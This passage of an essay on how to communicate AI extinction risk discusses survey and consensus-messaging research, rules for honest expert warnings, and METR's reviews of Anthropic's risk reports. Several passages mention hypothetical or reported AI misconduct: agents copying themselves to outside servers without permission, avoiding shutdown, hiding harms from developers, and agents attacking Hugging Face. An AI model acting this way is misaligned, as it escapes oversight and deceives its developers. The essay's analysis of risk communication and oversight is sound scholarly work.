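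Other details mattered more than the arguments did. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. When the group removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly. People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons, perhaps because a button marked "<1%" makes a low answer seem respectable. If counterarguments or the answer format can affect estimates more than the argument does, most people's p(doom) is not a settled opinion, and no one could damage or repair it very precisely.

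The Rutgers survey gives another reason to doubt that the public will check the reasoning for itself. Fifty-nine percent of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether each of twelve statements about AI was accurate, and on average they got 48 percent right, about what they would have got by guessing. Daily users were much more confident but scored 49 percent.

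### What climate researchers learned about citing experts

Climate researchers have studied the effect of citing experts for much longer. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. People's estimates of the share of scientists who agree rose by about 13 percentage points. The researchers called the belief that scientists agree a "gateway belief" because, on their account, it makes people more convinced that climate change is real and worrying, and then more willing to support action.

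Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale, reanalysed the data in 2017 and disputed the gateway effect. He agreed that the message changed what people believed about scientific agreement, but he found no significant difference between those who had read it and those who hadn't in their beliefs about the climate or their support for action. Van der Linden and his colleagues answered that the effect works in steps and that researchers should measure each step. But people who accept climate change also tend to think that scientists agree about it, so a correlation between the two beliefs doesn't prove that one causes the other.

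Later studies measured what the two sides disagreed about, and both can find some support in the results. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Hearing about a consensus changed people's beliefs about what scientists think by 0.55 standard deviations, and their beliefs about the facts by 0.12. If 100 people who hadn't heard the message were lined up in order of their belief, an average person who had heard it would stand at about place 71 for the belief about scientists, but only at about place 55 for the belief about the facts.

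In 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues published similar results from a test of more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. The message had a sizeable effect on how much agreement people perceived among climate scientists (0.47), small effects on beliefs about climate change (0.06 to 0.10) and no direct effect on support for public action. Telling some participants that 88 percent of climate scientists also consider climate change a crisis added nothing. People who distrusted climate scientists did not dismiss the basic message just because it came from an authority, and it worked somewhat better on them, apparently because they had underestimated the agreement more.

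If AI resembles climate change in this respect, lists of signatures will have shifted people's beliefs about what experts think a good deal, but their beliefs about whether AI is dangerous only a little. The extinction statement's organisers would have reason to be satisfied with that, since they wanted to show that the worry was respectable. But open letters would then be unlikely to explain a 19-point rise in concern among liberals.

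The comparison fails because AI researchers don't agree about extinction the way climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. Their median estimate is only 5 percent. An honest message about expert opinion would have to include this, and it could have the opposite effect from the one campaigners hope for, because a fair part of the audience would find it reassuring. The Americans in AI Impacts' poll were already more worried than the median researcher. In the Politico poll, 17 percent of the public chose "almost certain", which very few AI researchers would do.

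### The same warning from someone else

No published trial on existential risk from AI seems to have isolated the effect of who gives the warning. To do that, researchers could show people the same short warning, randomly attributed to Hinton, the head of a frontier lab, an unknown professor, or no one. Any difference between the groups would then have to come from the speaker. Field gave his experts texts by different authors, but the texts differed too, and the experiments on whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms compared topics rather than speakers.

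In a spring 2023 poll, 69 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. But the question mentioned that 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". The pollsters could easily have measured how much of the support was due to the leaders by not mentioning them to half of the respondents.

If a famous name has about the same effect on belief as a consensus message (0.12 standard deviations), a trial would need about 1,100 readers per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 45 readers per version, as in the AI Impacts poll, the effect would have to be about five times as large for the same chance of detection.

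Such a study would also have to measure more than belief. A warning from the head of OpenAI might make people more worried about AI but less inclined to trust the next person who warns them, and a survey that measured only p(doom) would make that look like a success. So the researchers should also ask how much people trust the speaker and other researchers who give such warnings, and repeat the questions some months later, when people may have forgotten who gave the warning and no catastrophe has happened.

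## Better rules for communicating AI risk

In 2020 the journalist Michael Blastland and four researchers, including the statistician David Spiegelhalter, published advice in *Nature* on communicating evidence. Their main rule was to inform people, not persuade them. They also recommended balance without false balance, openness about uncertainty and the quality of the evidence, and answering misinformation before it spreads. A speaker who sets out to persuade has a reason to leave out whatever weakens the case, and listeners who notice the omissions will trust the rest less.

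People who warn about AI can't follow this advice completely, because most of them want governments to act. But they can argue for a policy and still make it easy for listeners to check the argument. Nobody seems to have tested rules for doing this in warnings about AI, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects, and some of it is discouraging.

### Rules for the speaker

A warning should include the main reasons for it and the step in the argument most open to doubt, so that listeners know which question to ask next. Bill Gates gave no reasons for his 2015 warning, so readers could judge it only by how much they trusted him. Someone with 20 seconds on television could say that companies are building systems that plan and act, that nobody can choose those systems' goals directly, and that she is least sure whether a system with the wrong goals would seize control.

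Candour of this kind can make a warning less persuasive. In AI Impacts' poll, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them when counterarguments came with the argument. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of persuasion experiments found that messages which raise an objection and refute it tend to persuade better than one-sided messages, while those which leave the objection unanswered tend to persuade worse. So a speaker can mention objections she can answer without becoming less persuasive, but she loses persuasiveness by admitting one she can't answer, even though her listeners most need to hear it.

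Speakers should also say which of their claims fall within their expertise. Geoffrey Hinton could tell an interviewer that he speaks as an expert about what neural networks can learn, and as a worried citizen about whether governments will react in time. No experiment seems to have measured whether listeners use such labels, but Hinton could have used one to warn young doctors which half of his remark about radiologists to doubt. Editors will often cut the label, though. A full warning about AI risk also needs several speakers, since nobody is an expert on all five steps of the argument.

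The evidence that disclosing interests helps is surprisingly poor, though it is probably the first rule most people would suggest. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each got advice from someone who had examined the jar closely, and some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the added exaggeration.

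Disclosing a financial interest helps only if listeners can tell how much to discount the speaker's claims. "I run an AI company" is too vague for that. If Sam Altman asks for licences, he could say what a licence would cost OpenAI and what it would cost a start-up with ten employees. Removing the interest is better where possible. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for example, requires evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they evaluate.

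A speaker who gives a probability should report her independent impression separately from her all-things-considered belief, as Hinton has done with his two estimates. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Switzerland factual questions, such as the length of the border with Italy. When the students could see each other's guesses and revise their own, their answers converged and they became more confident, but the group as a whole was no more accurate. Anyone who saw only the final guesses would have mistaken the agreement for a well-supported consensus. The same could happen with p(doom), especially if forecasters start from published figures. The drawback is that a journalist given two numbers will usually print only one, probably the more alarming one.

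People who warn of a distant catastrophe should make some forecasts that anyone can check within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept such forecasts because a forecaster can build a meaningful record on them. But they point out that the easiest questions to settle often matter least. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, over 1,300 people had together put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 percent. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

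Forecasts about the later steps of the argument would be more useful. A speaker could give the probability that, by the end of 2028, an AI agent will copy itself to an outside server without permission, or that a developer will find a hidden goal in a model already on sale. Such forecasts can embarrass the person who makes them, and someone who never makes one can look wiser than a rival who made one and was wrong.

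### What it costs to admit doubt

Many of these rules involve showing uncertainty, which experts often fear will make the public trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people, published in *PNAS* in 2020. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global temperature. Some saw only a number, some saw the number with a range, and some read in words that the number was uncertain.

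People noticed the uncertainty, but they trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less. Most of that drop in trust occurred when the uncertainty was described in words, while a numerical range had little or no effect. For AI risk, this suggests that "between 0.25 and 12 percent" is safer to say than "experts are uncertain".

The comparison with unemployment makes estimates of AI risk look more reliable than they are, though. Statisticians measure unemployment, and the range around their figure is narrow. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ by a factor of 50 or more because experts disagree about how the world works. A 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that technical uncertainty, such as error ranges, usually has no effect on audiences or a positive one, while disagreement among experts tends to have a negative effect. AI researchers who are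 open about their disagreements should therefore expect to lose some trust, but they would probably lose more if listeners first heard of a consensus and then discovered that Yann LeCun didn't share it.

### Rules for reporting what experts think

Anyone who reports a survey of experts should give the number of people asked, the number who answered, the wording of the question and the spread of the answers. Claims such as "half of AI researchers" went wrong because people repeating them dropped these details one at a time. The details don't take much space. A newspaper could write that AI Impacts invited thousands of published AI researchers to a survey in 2023, that 15 percent took part, and that 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. It could add that the median answer was 5 percent and that nine in ten answers lay between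 0 and 70 percent.

People who see that range will rightly take the 5 percent less seriously. A mean can hide even more than a median. If nine forecasters say 1 percent and one says 60, their mean is 6.9 percent, which none of them believes. The same can happen within one person's estimate. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund essay contest, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when someone multiplies several probabilities that could each be wrong by orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 percent, but he asks readers to look instead at the whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent.

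This mostly inconveniences headline writers, since a range from 0 to 70 percent makes a poor headline. Narayanan and Kapoor would go further and have policymakers ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' guesses. That seems right for policymakers who want to know the size of the risk, but a survey with a decent response rate can still show them how many researchers share Hinton's worry.

### Whether to publish a probability of extinction at all

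Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to governments using forecasters' probabilities of extinction, though they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing them. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and a forecaster's estimate of 10 percent doesn't provide one unless the forecaster can explain where it came from.

They see three ways to arrive at a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid by combining physics with counts of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and people's judgements vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates still ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent after months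 of discussion.

Nor would an excellent track record help much. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. If something has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, she overstates it ten thousandfold, yet this hardly affects her score. With the Brier score, her average disadvantage is roughly 0.01³, or one in a million. Luck moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.3, and averaging over *N* forecasts reduces this to

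0.3 / √*N*

which is clearly smaller than one in a million only when *N* reaches about a trillion. With a logarithmic score, which punishes misplaced confidence more harshly, it would still take about a hundred million forecasts to expose her. Even if she never went below 10 percent, the same formulas give about a million forecasts for the Brier score and ten thousand for the logarithmic one.

Forecasters who defend probability estimates reply that people who leave them out are still guessing, only less openly. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20 to 80 percent. They had all agreed on the wording without noticing how much their estimates differed. A probability also lets readers hold a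 forecaster to account, at least on questions whose answers will eventually be known.

Numbers don't prevent confusion, however. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay asked whether, given the uncertainty, policies should also have to help if the risk is high. This is a good objection, especially since the essay makes its own forecast about extinction, though without a number. It asserts that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and leaves the argument for that to a later essay.

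The size of the risk depends on what people do about it. Two forecasters may both say 5 percent, one because she expects governments to act in time and the other because he thinks AI is fairly safe whatever governments do. They would want opposite policies. Anyone who publishes a probability should therefore state the assumptions behind it, for instance "10 percent if companies carry on as they are, and 3 percent if they slow down". A minister who hears a bare number should ask for the assumptions and the reasoning before acting on it.

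### Words with fixed meanings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which sums up climate science for governments, tries to solve Kent's problem with an agreed vocabulary:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

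The panel also rates its confidence in each finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. It generally gives a likelihood only when its confidence is high enough. By these standards, experts might have high confidence that training sometimes produces unintended goals, but they would have low confidence in any statement about extinction and would not assign it a likelihood.

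People may mistake "low confidence" for "low risk". The IPCC partly addresses this problem by advising its authors to report a low-confidence finding only if it is a matter of major concern, and to explain why they are reporting it.

David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's likelihood terms in 24 countries and found that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Readers interpreted the terms more accurately when the text gave the numbers beside the words.

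Companies have begun to use similar language. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case into numbered claims, which makes the case much easier to dispute than a general assurance. In its headings, the report calls it "very unlikely" that the models have a severe and pervasive misalignment nobody knows about, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models did. Someone who read only the headings could take these as 10 percent and 55 percent, which leaves a 4.5 percent chance of a misalignment that the safeguards don't contain. Another reader could take them as 1 percent and 75 percent, which leaves a 0.25 percent chance, 18 times lower.

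The *International AI Safety Report* records disagreement mostly in plain sentences. Governments and international organisations nominated its advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues state that the experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content. IPCC authors have less freedom because governments approve their main summaries line by line, but this approval also makes it harder for governments to disown what the IPCC publishes.

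Computer Weekly quotes Bengio and colleagues as writing that AI progress "could plateau near current capability levels, slow, remain steady, or accelerate dramatically". This is honest, but it covers every possibility, so it can't turn out wrong. An official making plans would want to know which of the four outcomes the experts think most likely. Similarly, their statement that opinion on loss of control "varies greatly" could describe estimates from 2 to 10 percent or from 0 to 70 percent. For the next edition, they could ask the hundred or so contributors for their estimates anonymously and publish the spread.

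### Asking opponents what divides them

A list of opinions, however well reported, doesn't explain why people disagree. To find out why, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions whose answers would change the minds of worried and sceptical forecasters. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

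Even the best questions would have closed only a small part of the gap, so the project mostly failed as a way to reach agreement. It was much better at locating the disagreement, which had seemed to be about whether AI is dangerous but was largely about how soon. When the forecasters considered the next thousand years instead of the period to 2100, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or a drastic fall in human wellbeing, at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent.

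Journalists could easily use the method. Interviewers who have Hinton and LeCun in the studio usually ask each of them how worried he is. They would learn more by asking each what he would have to see in the next three years to move halfway towards the other's view.

### Letting outsiders look

Frontier labs know things about their models that nobody else can check, so some now let outsiders review their claims. Anthropic's report of August 2026 argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training,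 and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic leaves out the most important part, which is that the agreement rested on the model's lack of ability. That is a good reason not to worry about this model, but it becomes a worse reason with every new release. A review should therefore assess the argument separately from the conclusion. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also did this for Anthropic's previous report, finding that it didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

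A review can also lead a company to correct itself. In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version it received on 3 March. METR (2026) expected the public report to change accordingly.

But the reader now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) thinks nobody should. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but its readers, like the people who guessed the value of the coins, don't know how much to discount what they are told.

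Cotra (2026), who works at METR, proposes a better remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Evaluators would publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists need only trust them not to lie. Those scientists could then form their own judgements and tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. In its pilot study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had to withhold almost nothing important to the conclusions, and it told readers when it did.

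This principle became harder to follow once METR could see more. For the review in October, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. By November METR had close to an employee's access, and studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

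Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence was that it could help other developers speed up. That is respectable if speed is part of the danger, but withholding the evidence also suits the company. METR's rule is to disclose whether its conclusions depend on redacted evidence, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

### The 22 words, rewritten

The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 broke nearly all of these rules, deliberately and with great success. A version that followed them might have read like this:

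> AI may one day cause human extinction, and governments should work to prevent this as they do with pandemics and nuclear war. No AI system could do it today. We expect companies to build systems that outperform people at science, strategy and persuasion, and nobody knows how to make sure that such systems pursue the goals we intend. If they sought power, people might be unable to stop them. The most doubtful step in this argument is whether they would seek power at all, and our evidence on that is mostly theoretical. Those of us who research machine learning can speak as experts on how AI systems learn, but none of us is an expert on human extinction. Some of us run companies that build AI and could gain from strict rules. We disagree about the odds. Half of us put the chance of extinction by 2100 between __ and __ percent if governments do nothing new. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey, 738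 of the 4,271 AI researchers invited took part, and the median answer on extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent. We expect that by the end of 2026 an AI agent will have harmed an outside organisation and hidden this from its developers. If that doesn't happen, it will be a reason to trust us less.

The signers' estimates are left blank because the centre didn't publish them. The forecast looks good only because agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Signers in 2023 could easily have chosen an event that never happened, and would then have had to accept that their forecast was wrong.

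With this version, a listener could see that the case depends on power-seeking, read Carlsmith and Thorstad on it, and still be unconvinced. She would know that the machine-learning researchers were vouching for only part of the argument, and she could hold the signers to what they had claimed.

But it is about 210 words long, and its first sentence is as long as the original. Dan Hendrycks feared that people would object to small details, and this text has many. Altman might have refused to sign the sentence about companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky would probably not have agreed that power-seeking is doubtful. The centre would probably have got a few dozen signatures and much less coverage, and the statement would have done less to make the worry respectable, which was one of its aims.

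An easier improvement would have been for the centre to keep its one sentence and print beside each name the signer's field, employer and estimate of the risk, and which part of the argument the signer could vouch for. It contacted the signers individually to confirm their signatures, so it could have asked them a few more questions. Some would have declined to answer, and readers could have considered which questions they left blank.

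### Whether anyone would listen

Campaigners will object that people don't notice careful warnings. They have a point, since no METR review has reached anywhere near as many people as Jacob Coxon's resignation thread. If the danger is close, a warning that nobody notices is useless, however well it describes its limits.

But attention alone has achieved rather little, as the famous warnings of 2015 showed. And a specific admission can travel too. Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon, in which he said that Anthropic had no plan yet to align a superintelligence, got millions of views. (It also included the words "kill all humans", so caution can't take all the credit.)

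A short warning does no harm if people who want to check it can read a longer one. Few people will check, but some of them have power. Three weeks after METR published its assessment, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the redactions. White (2026), who runs Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, refused to hand over the missing evidence, but conceded that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne had something specific to ask for because METR had said exactly what was missing, which he would not have had from a bare estimate of 10 percent.
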